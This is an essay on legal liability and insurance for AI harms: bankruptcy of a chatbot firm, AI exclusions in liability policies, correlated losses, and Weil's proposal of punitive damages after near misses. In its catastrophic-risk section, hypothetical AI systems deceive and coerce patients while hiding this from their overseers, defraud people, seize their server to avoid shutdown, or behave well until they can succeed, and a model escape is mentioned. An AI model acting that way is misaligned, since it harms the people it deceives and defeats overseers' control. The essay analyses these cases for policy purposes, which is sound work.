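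Suppose $40 million remains to pay unsecured creditors, made up of suppliers owed $50 million and injured users with valid claims of $150 million. Each creditor would receive 20 cents on the dollar, so a family owed $5 million would get $1 million. The actual share could be much higher if few new victims come forward, or lower if the bankruptcy is expensive. Families who have already received their settlements will probably keep them, while any still waiting would join the other creditors. Families who can also sue Google have a defendant that can pay in full, but they would have to show that it was at fault too.

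Users who have not yet sued also risk never hearing of a deadline for claims. *Character.ai says its 163 million users are not bankruptcy creditors* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company maintains its users are not creditors and proposed to inform them through blog posts and links in the app. A teenager's parents who had deleted the app might never see these notices. They might still have a case against the buyer. In 2016 a federal appeals court let some drivers sue the new General Motors over faulty ignition switches, despite a "free and clear" sale, because the old company had not properly notified them. But that court's rulings do not bind a judge in Delaware.

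Claimants' interests can also conflict with other people's safety. State attorneys general asked the judge to exclude sensitive data, and models trained on it, from the sale. Character.AI has agreed not to transfer the accounts of users under 18. If the judge also excluded the models, the new owner could not profit from children's conversations, but the platform would sell for less and injured families would have less money to share.

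It is unclear whether the buyer could pay for future harm. Smirks and Pangs was formed on November 13, 2026, the day before Character.AI named it as an opening bidder. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that the company at first tried to conceal who was behind it, then identified the investment firm Octave Advisors. The new owner will be responsible for harm its chatbots cause after the sale, but if it owns little besides the platform, future victims may be no more able to collect compensation than those of the old company.

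### Making owners and directors pay

Legislatures could make a parent company pay whatever its subsidiary cannot. Some evidence suggests that this would change behaviour. A 1998 US Supreme Court decision made it harder to make parent companies pay for cleaning up their subsidiaries' pollution. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) found that toxic emissions by the affected subsidiaries then rose by 5% to 9%, apparently because they invested less in pollution control. Parent liability could have a smaller effect on companies that deploy AI, because harm from AI may be harder to trace than a chemical leak. A corporate group could also avoid the rule by buying the service from an independent start-up with no assets.

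In *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991), Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman proposed making shareholders pay any damages the company could not cover, in proportion to their holdings. If a deployer with $20 million caused $100 million of harm, an investor with 10% of the shares would owe $8 million. A venture capital firm with a seat on the board would have good reason to ask about testing. A small shareholder could do little except sell, and collecting from thousands of people in different countries would be expensive. The rule would also make it harder for careful start-ups to raise money, because investors cannot easily tell them from careless ones.

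If directors are personally liable, a director could lose her own savings in a lawsuit but does not pay for the $1 million test herself, so even a modest personal risk might persuade her to approve it. For the same reason, she might reject a product whose benefits greatly exceed its risks. Directors and managers are already liable for torts they personally commit, but directors who fail to supervise are usually liable only to their own company. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, shareholders sued Boeing's directors on the company's behalf and won a settlement of $237.5 million. Insurers paid it, and the money went to Boeing, not to the victims' families.

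A simpler remedy is to require every deployer to hold enough assets to pay. In the running example, a minimum of $33 million would make testing worthwhile if victims always sued and won. But the money would have to be kept in safe investments. If it could earn eight percentage points more elsewhere, holding it would cost about $2.7 million a year, more than the test's $2 million net benefit to society. The requirement would also exclude a small company with a useful product that could not raise the money.

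A rule requiring the test would cost $1 million, but the regulator would have to know which test to require. In Shavell's model, once a company's assets are low enough, adding liability to a well-chosen safety standard does not make the company more careful, because the threat of damages is too weak to make it exceed the standard. A less demanding alternative is to let deployers show that an insurer would pay, so that they pay an annual premium instead of holding the idle $33 million.

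## Liability insurance for AI

A liability insurer charges a company a premium and pays any damages the company owes, up to a limit, and usually its legal fees. Cristian Trout, a researcher who has worked for an AI insurer, cites an estimate in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) that liability insurers make about 90% of all payments to tort victims. The threat of a lawsuit therefore affects a fully insured deployer mainly through the premiums and conditions its insurer sets.

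### How insurance can increase or reduce care

Suppose the deployer in the running example is strictly liable and buys $100 million of cover. A fair premium, equal to the insurer's expected payout, would be $5 million if the deployer has not tested its product and $2 million if it has. Testing costs $1 million and saves $3 million in premiums, so the deployer tests.

This only works if the insurer can tell whether the deployer has tested. If it can't, the premium will be the same either way, and the deployer will skip a test that costs $1 million and saves it nothing. Economists call this tendency to take less care once someone else bears the loss "moral hazard". An insurer that expects it will charge $5 million. A deployer that could prove it had tested would spend only $3 million in total, so it has good reason to let the insurer check.

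Insurers can audit a company, make a safety standard a condition of cover, or refuse to insure a company that seems reckless. They can also refuse to pay a claim if the company broke the terms of its policy. An insurer that covers AI can attack a chatbot to test how easily it misbehaves.

A deductible, the part of a loss that the policyholder pays, requires no inspection by the insurer. If the deployer had to pay the first $34 million of any accident, the test would be worth 3% of that, or $1.02 million, and the deployer would run it. But a start-up with $20 million could not pay such a deductible, so its insurer has to monitor what it does. Some states, including California and New York, also leave part of the loss with the company by barring insurers from paying punitive damages.

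An insurer may even pay for precautions that none of its customers would buy. In the earlier example of the 500 retailers, the developer could halve the harm from bad safety advice for $1 million a year, but each retailer would save at most $5,000. An insurer that covered more than 200 of them would save over $1 million in claims and could pay the developer to do the work. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) gives historical examples. Property insurers funded standards for electrical equipment, and car insurers funded crash ratings and lobbied for compulsory airbags.

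### Why a small company would not buy enough cover

A company that cannot pay for the harm it might cause has little reason to insure against it. Suppose a deployer has only $20 million, and victims always sue and win. It has four choices.

| Choice | Expected cost to the company | Expected harm left with victims |
|---|---|---|
| No cover, no test | $1.0 million | $4.0 million |
| No cover, test | $1.4 million | $1.6 million |
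| $100 million of cover, no test | $5.0 million | None |
| $100 million of cover, test | $3.0 million | None |

The company will choose no cover and no test. If it bought full cover, most of the premium would pay for losses that bankruptcy already lets it avoid. A smaller policy, such as one for $25 million, would not protect its owners from this accident, because $75 million would remain unpaid and the victims would still take everything the company had. Insurance is worth buying for accidents the company could survive, such as a $2 million injury claim.

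Trout notes that AI developers can hardly do business with large companies unless they carry general liability and cyber insurance. A hospital that rents an AI agent wants to know that the supplier could pay if the agent harmed the hospital, but it has less reason to ask whether the supplier could compensate strangers who would never sue the hospital.

### Policies that do not mention AI

Most companies that deploy AI already have some liability insurance. Commercial general liability policies cover bodily injury and property damage. Errors-and-omissions policies cover customers' losses from faulty services, and cyber policies cover events such as data breaches. The law firm Jones Day (2026) adds that directors' and officers' policies may cover claims that a company overstated what its AI could do.

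Until recently these policies rarely mentioned AI, and insurers paid AI-related claims because nothing in the wording excluded them. Coverage lawyers call this "silent AI" (Lyons 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). When Trout surveyed coverage in 2025, brokers generally expected existing policies to cover most or all kinds of AI harm seen by then. Courts also tend to read ambiguous policies in the policyholder's favour.

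Silent cover helps victims but weakens deterrence, because an insurer that has not thought about AI will charge a retailer the same premium whether or not the retailer has tested its AI customer-service agent.

### The generative AI exclusions

In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts the standard wording behind most American general liability policies, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. ISO belongs to the data company Verisk. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, gives Verisk's description of the three main forms:

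- CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation.
- CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage from cover for a company's products and completed work.

Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), the text of CG 35 08, removes cover for harm "arising out of" generative AI. It defines generative AI as a machine-based system trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses", a definition that includes every large language model.

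A retailer's general liability policy would ordinarily cover the claim of the customer whose lungs were damaged after the retailer's agent told her how to clear a drain. The insurer could refuse to pay if the policy included form CG 40 47, because her injury arose out of the agent's advice, but would still have to pay if the policy included only CG 40 48.

Claims with a less direct link to AI will cause more disputes. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) gives the example of a builder who uses AI only for one estimate. If that estimate contributes to an accident, the AI exclusion could apply to the claim.

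Exclusions can improve deterrence or weaken it, depending on the deployer. A rich retailer that loses its cover must pay for its agent's mistakes itself, so it has more reason to supervise the agent than under a policy that didn't account for AI. A retailer with few assets may leave the customer uncompensated.

#### How many policies carry them

Nobody knows how many policies include these exclusions. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) reports a count by Trades Coverage, a company that sells insurance to contractors. By July 31, 2026, Trades Coverage had found 4,078 records of filings with state regulators, of which 2,369 were in force. There had been none in mid-2025. The count does not support the article's headline, because it covers filings rather than policies, and one insurer that files a form across the country can generate dozens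 of state-level records. The article also names some large insurers that had filed an ISO form or their own equivalent by April, including Chubb, Travelers and AIG.

A filing only gives an insurer permission to use a form. *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, from the insurance agents' trade association Big “I”, calls such forms a "back-pocket tool" that insurers may apply to some customers and not others. It also reports that seven insurers accounted for more than 60% of the generative AI exclusions in an analysis of January to April filings by the data firm Insuraviews. About 40% of the exclusions were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay only after a company has used up its ordinary cover. If insurers apply these forms widely, deployers will lose cover for their largest claims first.

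### What specialist insurers offer

Some insurers have instead written AI cover into their policies. In September 2026, Beazley confirmed that its cyber and technology policies cover AI (Insurance Journal's *Markets/Coverages*, 2026). Coalition, a cyber insurer, announced similar wording in December. It covers, for example, a technology business whose customer sues because an AI product has become less accurate over time (Insurance Journal's *Markets/Coverages*, 2026). Such cover mainly protects against financial claims, so it would not replace the bodily injury cover that CG 40 47 removes.

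Cowbell will start selling an AI liability policy on January 1, 2027, to American businesses whose AI agents handle customer service, payments or other operations. Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) reports that the policy may pay for discrimination claims and for bodily injury caused by relying on an AI system's output. It can also cover the insured business's own losses, such as money that an agent sent to the wrong account.

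The limits that specialist insurers advertise are small compared with a $100 million accident. Testudo offers American companies up to $8.5 million, according to Insurance Insider's *Testudo launches AI-focused GL cover backed by Lloyd’s*. Armilla AI (2026) advertises up to $25 million per organisation. Armilla and the insurer Chaucer also advertise a joint product with AI limits of "$25 million or more" and a further $10 million for cyber losses. These figures are maximums advertised by the sellers, and they do not show how many deployers have bought a policy or what limit a typical customer can get.

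Very large developers can buy more, but still little relative to their size. Semafor reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had secured up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though some sources disputed that figure. It also reported that Anthropic would pay part of its $1.5 billion book settlement from its own funds.

Several start-ups promise to do the monitoring that reduces moral hazard. Harbor, which raised $10 million in October 2026, plans to watch every AI agent a company runs, block harmful actions, and insure the remaining risk (Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026)). Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, sells insurance with audits and certification, according to Fortune (2025). If a deployer can get cover only by passing a serious audit, these companies could do much of what a safety regulator does. But they also need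 customers, and an easy audit attracts more of them.

### What makes AI hard to price

An insurer normally estimates next year's claims from past ones, but there have been few AI claims to use. John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, told investors in October 2026 that there had been "very limited claim activity to date" (Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Even the existing claims may be a poor guide to future ones, because a policy usually runs for a year, and in that time a deployer may replace its model several times or give its agent access to new systems.

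Trout thinks the complaint about missing data is overblown, because every new risk begins without a loss history. An insurer can test a chatbot thousands of times at little cost, which nobody could do with an early nuclear reactor. It also knows roughly what a copyright suit costs. Testing shows how often a chatbot gives a dangerous answer, but the insurer still has to estimate how often users will act on it and how often the injured will sue. Trout worries more about how fast the technology changes.

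Correlated losses are a separate problem that better data would not solve. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 deployers, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in a given year. It expects to pay $10 million a year. If the claims are independent, it will almost never pay more than $20 million, so $10 million of reserves on top of the premiums is enough.

Now suppose all 1,000 deployers use the same model, and a single flaw has a 1% chance of harming every deployer's customers at once. Claims still average $10 million a year, but the insurer will pay nothing in most years and $1 billion in a bad one. To be sure of paying, it must hold about $990 million in reserve. If that money could earn eight percentage points more elsewhere, holding it costs about $79 million a year. Each deployer's premium then rises from about $11,000 to nearly $90,000, even though its average losses are unchanged.

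Real losses would fall between these extremes, because the same flaw would harm some deployers' customers and not others'. Insurers normally spread large risks by covering companies in different industries and countries, but that helps less when companies everywhere rent models from the same few developers. Shared software caused an accident of this kind in 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. Trout puts the cost in the tens of billions of dollars.

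Insurers can protect themselves by keeping coverage limits low or excluding losses that affect many customers at once. Either measure leaves a deployer uninsured against the accidents it is least able to pay for.

### The lesson from cyber insurance

Insurers faced these problems with cyber insurance. They began selling it with little data, against a threat that kept changing, to companies that all depended on the same software. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), the law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff argue that cyber insurance did little to make those companies more secure, and they expect AI insurance to do no better.

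Companies did not have to report most cyberattacks, so insurers could not tell how common or costly the attacks were. A surge of ransomware in 2019 and 2020, in which criminals locked companies' files and demanded payment, surprised insurers, who doubled or tripled many premiums. Insurers judged customers' defences using long questionnaires that missed technical details. An insurer that asked for a more thorough inspection risked losing the customer to a less demanding rival. Most insurers therefore based premiums on a company's revenue or industry, which gave companies no financial reward for better security.

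Insurers also found it cheaper to manage claims than to prevent cyberattacks. After a breach, the insurer often supplied lawyers, who sometimes kept investigators' findings out of written reports so that nobody could use them in court. This made it harder for the company to learn what had gone wrong and for the insurer to learn which precautions worked. Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to treat AI similarly, by hiring lawyers and demanding symbolic safeguards.

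Trout accepts much of this history but thinks cyber insurance has improved. Insurers now scan customers' systems continuously for weaknesses, and they have agreed on some basic requirements, such as a second proof of identity at login. He also argues that crude premiums still do some good, because if premiums rise with revenue or the scale of deployment, a company pays more as it exposes more people to risk.

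His last point is correct but limited. Suppose the insurer charges the deployer $4 million whether or not it tests. A product that earns less than $4 million won't reach the market, so there will be fewer dangerous products, but the deployer still has no reason to test the products it does release. The improvement in cyber insurance is also weaker than Trout suggests. He notes that insurers now control their losses and make a profit, but they can do that by raising premiums and lowering limits while their customers suffer just as many attacks.

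AI may be easier to inspect than a company's computer security. An insurer can ask a pharmacy's chatbot questions and count the dangerous answers instead of relying on a questionnaire. The insurer would find it much harder to judge whether the developer of the underlying model had guarded against misuse by criminals. Schwarcz and Wolff's pessimism is therefore more convincing for rare and hidden dangers than for mistakes a deployer's customers could encounter every day.

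Trout reaches almost the opposite conclusion about where insurance can help most. He argues that insurance can improve on existing incentives only where something has weakened them. Customers already punish companies for unreliable products, so insurers have little to add there. They could add most for large accidents that harm outsiders, because developers racing for market share neglect those accidents and an insurer that had to pay for them would not. This argument applies only if insurers cover such accidents. Trout notes that they mostly avoid doing so at present, and he expects this to continue unless governments intervene.

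Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, would gain from wider use of AI insurance, but he finished the research behind his argument before joining, and the company did not fund it. He and his critics both want companies to report AI incidents, partly because insurers could then price the risk better. Neither side expects the insurance market to make AI safe without help from public policy.

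### Strict liability and the total cost of insurance

The law professor Mark Geistfeld has argued that strict liability can raise the total cost of insurance as well as shift it from victims to companies. Many victims already have health or property insurance, which pays regardless of who caused the injury. Covering the same losses through liability insurance costs more, because the insurer must also pay for lawyers and compensate victims for pain and suffering. Few people choose to insure themselves against pain and suffering, but under strict liability they pay for that cover through the price of the product.

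In the running example, $2 million of expected harm remains after testing. Strict liability moves that cost from the victims and their own insurers to the deployer's insurer. If legal and other costs add a dollar for every dollar that reaches a victim, as in the estimates Shavell cites, the deployer's premium will be about $4 million instead of $2 million.

Geistfeld's argument works best for ordinary injuries to people with good insurance of their own, and less well for losses that the victim's insurance does not cover. Strict liability also saves some legal costs, since nobody has to argue about whether the company was careless. Trout favours it for catastrophic harm because insurers would then gain less from legal manoeuvres and more from preventing accidents. A legislature could accept both arguments by keeping negligence for everyday chatbot mistakes and using strict liability for rare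 disasters.

### The case for and against compulsory cover

Most American states require drivers to carry liability insurance, partly because many drivers could not pay for a serious crash themselves. Weil proposes extending the requirement to AI, but this would need an AI statute, so the proposal cannot support the claim that tort liability and reputation are enough on their own.

The benefit is clearest for the deployer with $20 million. If the law required it to buy $100 million of cover, and the insurer could observe testing, the deployer's cheapest choice would be to test and pay the $2 million premium. Victims would be sure of payment. The deployer would drop a product that would earn only $2.5 million, just as a richer company would under strict liability.

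Compulsory cover can help even when the limit is much lower than the harm. Suppose the law required $25 million of cover, about what specialist insurers now advertise. Testing would reduce the premium by $0.75 million and the expected loss of the company's own assets by $0.6 million. The total saving of $1.35 million exceeds the cost of the test. Trout cites evidence from environmental law that requiring insurance can reduce harm.

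But compulsory insurance can also make a company less careful. A deployer with $50 million and no insurance would test, because the test is worth $1.5 million to it. If the law required it to buy full coverage from an insurer that could not observe testing, it would stop testing. A $34 million deductible would restore this deployer's incentive to test, but a poorer deployer could not pay that much. A compulsory scheme therefore needs insurers that inspect their customers as well as a minimum limit, and Schwarcz and Wolff's account of cyber insurance gives little reason to assume that insurers will do so.

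An insurance requirement also becomes a ban if no insurer will sell the required cover. If only a few will, those few decide which companies may deploy AI, and they could exclude a small company with a careful product because they do not understand what it does. Premiums that reflect correlated losses would also fall heavily on small companies.

A large company could meet the requirement by insuring with a "captive", a subsidiary that exists only to insure its parent. Trout would not allow this, because a captive is not independent and gives its parent no new reason to take care. He proposes instead that the major AI developers form a mutual, a non-profit insurer owned by its policyholders. Each developer would pay for part of its rivals' accidents, so it would want to see how carefully they work. If the developers did not form a mutual voluntarily, governments could require them to insure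 against catastrophes through a pool run by insurers.

A mutual would know more about frontier AI than any ordinary insurer. But it would have very few members, and a weakness common to their models could produce claims against all of them in the same year. The members would also be competitors with a say in the safety standards a new rival had to meet and the premiums it had to pay. American law partly protects insurers from antitrust suits, though Trout notes that it would not let a mutual shut out a rival arbitrarily.

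## Catastrophic and very rare losses

Insurance lets a deployer pay for a larger accident than it could afford alone, but some accidents would cost more than the company and all its insurers could pay together. Weil calls a risk on that scale uninsurable. He said on AXRP that insurance policies tend to top out at around $10 billion. American regulators value a life at roughly $10 million when they assess safety rules, so a $10 billion policy would cover about 1,000 deaths. If terrorists used an AI system to build a biological weapon that killed a million people, the loss would be about $10 trillion.

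Even if a deployer could pay, a catastrophe could leave courts unable to hear cases or enforce judgments, and after human extinction nobody would be left to bring a claim. Van der Merwe and colleagues also note that judges sometimes limit a company's liability for very large harms because they consider "enormous" or "indeterminate" liability unfair or bad for society.

### How much of the harm is out of reach

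Suppose a deployer releases an AI agent that has a 1% chance of causing a $1 billion accident and a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $10 million from the accident and $1 billion from the catastrophe, so the catastrophe accounts for 99% of the total even though it will almost certainly never happen.

Suppose also that the deployer and its insurers could pay at most $100 billion, ten times the limit Weil mentioned. On average, they would pay $10 million for the accident and $10 million for the catastrophe, even if every victim sued and won. That is $20 million for risks that would cost society an average of about $1 billion.

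Weil believes that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes too large to compensate. Whether this is true depends on how likely such catastrophes are, and experts disagree widely about that. If the chance of catastrophe in the example were one in 10 million, it would add only $1 million of expected harm, and ordinary liability would cover most of the risk.

Even a tiny chance of a loss can matter if the loss is large enough. Weil imagines a company with a 50% chance of making $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. The company's expected gain is $50 billion. Counting only the eight billion people now alive, and valuing each life at $10 million, the world's expected loss is $80 billion. The company's owners would die too, but their lives are a very small part of that loss.

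### Weil's proposal

Since a court cannot collect damages after such a catastrophe, Weil proposes that it make the company pay earlier, after a near miss. A near miss is a limited accident that reveals the same danger but causes harm the company can still pay for.

Weil's example is an AI system that recruits patients for a trial of a risky new drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people and hides this from its human overseers. The drug injures 100 participants, who each suffer $100,000 of harm and sue. He thinks the company was lucky, because a system that would do this might have waited for a chance to pursue a more ambitious goal and done far more damage.

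The court would first award the participants $10 million in ordinary compensation. The jury would then estimate the uninsurable risk that the company ran when it deployed the system. In Weil's calculation, this was a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, or $2 billion in expected harm. The court would add that $2 billion as punitive damages, or $20 million for each participant.

Weil, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a general formula for one plaintiff's share, S:

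S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

N is the expected harm from uninsurable catastrophes, CP is the plaintiff's compensation, and CT is the total compensable harm that the company's conduct was expected to cause. EP measures how much precautions against the plaintiff's type of injury also reduce the risk of catastrophe. If precautions that halve the risk of the injury also halve the risk of catastrophe, EP is 1. If they reduce the risk of catastrophe by only 10%, EP is 0.2. EA is the average of this measure over all the compensable injuries.

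A company that fears punitive damages will try to prevent the near miss, but this makes catastrophe less likely only if the same precautions reduce both risks. The whole proposal depends on this condition, which the last part of the formula expresses as a ratio. The ratio directs more of the damages to the injuries most closely connected to the catastrophe. However, if every injury is only weakly connected to it, the ratio is still 1 and the company still owes the full N.

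Weil is inconsistent about CT. He defines it as the harm expected before deployment, but later says that courts need only estimate the harm the system has actually done, and his clinical trial example follows the second approach. The difference is large. If the trial had only a 1% chance of going wrong, a $2 billion award would cost the company just $20 million on average. The first definition produces the $200 billion award needed to make the company bear the whole risk.

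The same reasoning applies to the deployer with the AI agent. Its 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe is an expected loss of $1 billion. If the $1 billion accident is the near miss and has a 1-in-100 chance of happening, courts would have to award $100 billion in punitive damages for it to make the deployer bear that expected loss.

That sum may also be too large to collect. It is about nine months of Alphabet's 2025 profit and would bankrupt almost any deployer. If the company and its insurers could pay only $10 billion, the company would expect to pay $100 million for a risk with an expected harm of $1 billion. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil expresses this limit as a multiple of what the company and its insurers could pay. The multiple equals the number of near misses for every catastrophe, so punitive damages can cover a catastrophe 1,000 times that amount if there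 are 1,000 near misses, but only ten times if there are ten.

### Preventing only the near misses

A company might find it cheaper to eliminate embarrassing small accidents than to make its system safe. For example, it could train an agent not to deceive patients in clinical trials without removing its underlying tendency to deceive. Weil's formula is meant to make this unprofitable. If the company makes near misses rarer without reducing the chance of catastrophe, each remaining near miss leads to a larger damages award.

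The table shows how this would work for the deployer with the AI agent. It covers punitive damages only.

| Precaution | Chance of near miss | Chance of catastrophe | Award after a near miss | Expected cost if the company can pay any award | Expected cost if it can pay only $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1 in 10,000 | $100 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Halves both risks | 0.5% | 1 in 20,000 | $100 billion | $500 million | $500 million |
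| Halves near misses only | 0.5% | 1 in 10,000 | $200 billion | $1 billion | $500 million |
| Halves catastrophes only | 1% | 1 in 20,000 | $50 billion | $500 million | $500 million |

A company that could pay any award would gain nothing by preventing only near misses. But a company that can pay no more than $100 billion saves $500 million from any of the three precautions, including the one that leaves the catastrophe as likely as before, so it will choose the cheapest. Weil told AXRP that he worries about companies fixing the small cases without solving the larger problem. His formula prevents this only if the company can pay the larger awards.

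The formula also assumes that the jury can recognise a precaution that reduces only the risk of catastrophe, and will lower the award accordingly. *Product Safety in the Age of AI* (Chen and Hua, 2024) examines what happens when damages depend only on ordinary accidents. It models a partly autonomous product, such as a self-driving vehicle. The product's AI can cause ordinary accidents that harm third parties, as human users can, and also creates an extreme risk of harm so large that full liability is impractical. Because the company does not bear the whole extreme risk, it may give the AI too much autonomy. Making the company pay more than the actual harm after ordinary accidents can correct this and leave society better off, even if the higher damages discourage some research.

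The right level of liability can also produce the right amount of what they call balanced research, which reduces the AI's risks in general, but not of research that targets only the extreme risk. Suppose a court multiplied the damages for the agent's $1 billion accident by 101, and the deployer could pay. The deployer's expected payment would equal the total expected harm of $1.01 billion. Research that halved both risks would save the deployer $505 million, the same amount it saved society. Research that halved only the risk of catastrophe would save society $500 million but save the deployer nothing, because ordinary accidents would be as common and as expensive as before.

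In the 2026 *Economic Journal* version of their paper, Chen and Hua add that regulation limiting the extreme risk can do better in this case. A regulator can directly require a precaution against catastrophe, even one that prevents no ordinary accidents.

### Catastrophes without warning

Some catastrophes may have no near misses. A capable system with dangerous aims might behave well until it could succeed. Weil expects many systems to reveal their aims sooner, because they have narrow or short-term goals or try something beyond their abilities. For example, one might defraud people online to gather money and take over the server it runs on before anyone shuts it down.

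He adds that the proposal can work without many near misses. If a company expects a good chance of having one and takes enough care as a result, none may ever happen. A developer also cannot be sure that its particular system will give no warning, since a slightly different system might give one. The OpenAI model's escape in July 2026 suggests that some warnings occur.

These replies are less convincing for misuse. If a terrorist group asks a chatbot to help it make a pathogen and the attempt fails, nobody is injured, so nobody can sue, however close the group came. Tort liability works only if an accident injures someone but is small enough for the company to stay solvent. Weil concedes that if such accidents are unlikely, governments may need to require approval before dangerous systems are released, as the US Food and Drug Administration does for drugs.

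### Asking a jury for a tiny probability

To set the award, the jury must estimate the risk as a reasonable person with the company's information would have at deployment. Weil suggests breaking this risk down into specific routes to catastrophe. For each route, tests would estimate the chance that the system could follow it, and the chance that the system would do so if it could. If each chance is 1%, the route has a 1-in-10,000 chance of leading to catastrophe. Adding up the expected harm from the identified routes gives a minimum estimate of N, because the testers may have missed others.

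Each side would call experts, who would disagree. A tenfold error is easy to make with such small numbers, and would change the agent's award from $100 billion to $10 billion. Weil doesn't think juries need to be precise, because companies respond to the award they expect, and errors would cancel out as long as juries were not biased in one direction.

Random errors in jury awards leave deterrence intact when the average award is correct, but only if the company can pay the high awards as well as the low ones. Suppose the right award is $100 billion, and juries are equally likely to set it at $20 billion or $180 billion. If the company can pay only $100 billion, it will pay $60 billion on average, so the errors reduce deterrence by 40%.

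Weil's better reply is that any policy to reduce the risk must assume something about its size. A regulator has to do so before anything has gone wrong, while a jury has seen the system fail, and the regulator must also know what to do about the risk. But regulators do not always need a precise estimate, whereas a punitive award has to be a particular sum. If a $10 million precaution would halve the risk of a catastrophe that would do $10 trillion of harm, it is worth requiring whether that risk is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000, because it would prevent $500 million of expected harm in the first case and $50 million in the second.

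The economist Robin Hanson has proposed limiting juries' discretion with a checklist of features of a feared AI catastrophe. A fixed formula would set higher damages the more of these features a near miss displayed. Weil considers Hanson's formula arbitrary and doubts that juries could answer each item with a yes or no. He would welcome a better formula, which a legislature could require juries to use.

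### Constitutional limits

American courts would probably not allow awards of this kind under existing law. Most cases would not meet the requirement of malice or recklessness, and Weil does not expect judges to drop it. The US Constitution's guarantee of due process is another obstacle.

In *BMW v. Gore*, the 1996 case of the repainted car, the US Supreme Court told courts to consider how reprehensible the company's conduct was, how the punitive damages compared with the harm, and what fines the law set for similar conduct. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), an insurer had refused to settle a claim against one of its customers. The Court rejected punitive damages of $145 million on top of $1 million in compensation, a ratio of 145 to 1, which is lower than the 200 to 1 in Weil's clinical trial.

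A 1993 decision is more favourable to Weil. The Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages against an oil and gas company whose victim had lost $19,000, partly because the company's scheme could have cost the victim millions. Punitive damages can therefore reflect harm that did not happen. But in 2007 the Court held that a jury may not punish a company for harming people outside the lawsuit, and explained that the potential harm in its earlier cases was harm to the plaintiff. Almost all of N is potential harm to people other than the plaintiff.

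Weil suggested on AXRP that legislation might solve the constitutional problem, because a statute would give companies fair warning of the damages they faced. Fair warning was one of the Court's concerns in *Gore*, but a statute would not remove the rule about people outside the lawsuit. A legislature might have more success if it made the company pay the state instead of the plaintiffs. Weil already proposes sending part of the punitive damages to an AI safety fund. The more of the money that goes to the state or such a fund, the more the proposal resembles a fine or a tax.

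### Races and misjudged risks

Weil also accepts that liability would not fully correct for a race between companies. If the first company to build a more capable system takes most of the profit, each company has a reason to hurry, and the prospect of paying damages may not outweigh it. In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) describes a developer that publishes details of a powerful model. Its rivals catch up, the leading company rushes out its next system, and that system injures someone. The publication made the accident more likely, but no court would hold the developer that published liable for it. Weil would consider antitrust exemptions so that companies could agree to slow down, and international agreements for races between countries.

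Companies also respond to the risk they believe they face. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn of a "winner's curse", in which the companies that deploy most eagerly are those that have most underestimated the danger. If the deployer of the AI agent wrongly thinks a near miss is 100 times less likely than it is, it will expect to pay $10 million in punitive damages instead of $1 billion. Weil proposes compulsory insurance to address this, since an insurer has its own reasons to be cautious. That would help with losses up to the insurer's limit, but an insurer has no more reason than its customer to worry about losses above that limit.

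Some of the work that would reduce the danger is also a public good. A company that discovers how to make AI systems more reliable cannot easily stop its competitors from using the discovery, so it will invest too little even if it pays for all the harm it causes. Weil would use prizes and subsidies to encourage this work. He would also need other tools for governments that deploy AI, because they are often immune from lawsuits and their officials care more about votes than damages.

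### The nuclear precedent

Since 1957, the United States has had a special liability system for nuclear accidents. Private companies were reluctant to build plants that could expose them to unlimited claims, so the Price-Anderson Act capped those claims and required operators to arrange in advance for the money to pay them.

The owner of each US nuclear plant buys $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the large reactors share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). With 95 reactors, this second layer totals about $15 billion. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the whole pool at more than $16 billion, including a surcharge on the second layer. After a serious release of radiation, operators give up most of their legal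 defences, so victims do not have to prove carelessness. The same money pays the claims whether the operator, a supplier or someone else was legally responsible.

Nobody owes victims anything above the cap. Congress would have to decide whether to pay them more, and the act specifies no source for the money (Congressional Research Service, 2018). *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points out that capping liability does not limit the harm itself.

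Japan's experience suggests that removing the cap would not have achieved much either. Japanese law makes nuclear operators strictly liable without limit. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, the operator, Tokyo Electric Power, could not pay, and the government took control of it and financed the compensation. In 2016 the government estimated the total cost, including dismantling the reactors, at about ¥21.5 trillion, then nearly $190 billion. Unlimited liability had not made the industry face its risks. Kierans and colleagues cite research finding that Japan's nuclear governance had encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge.

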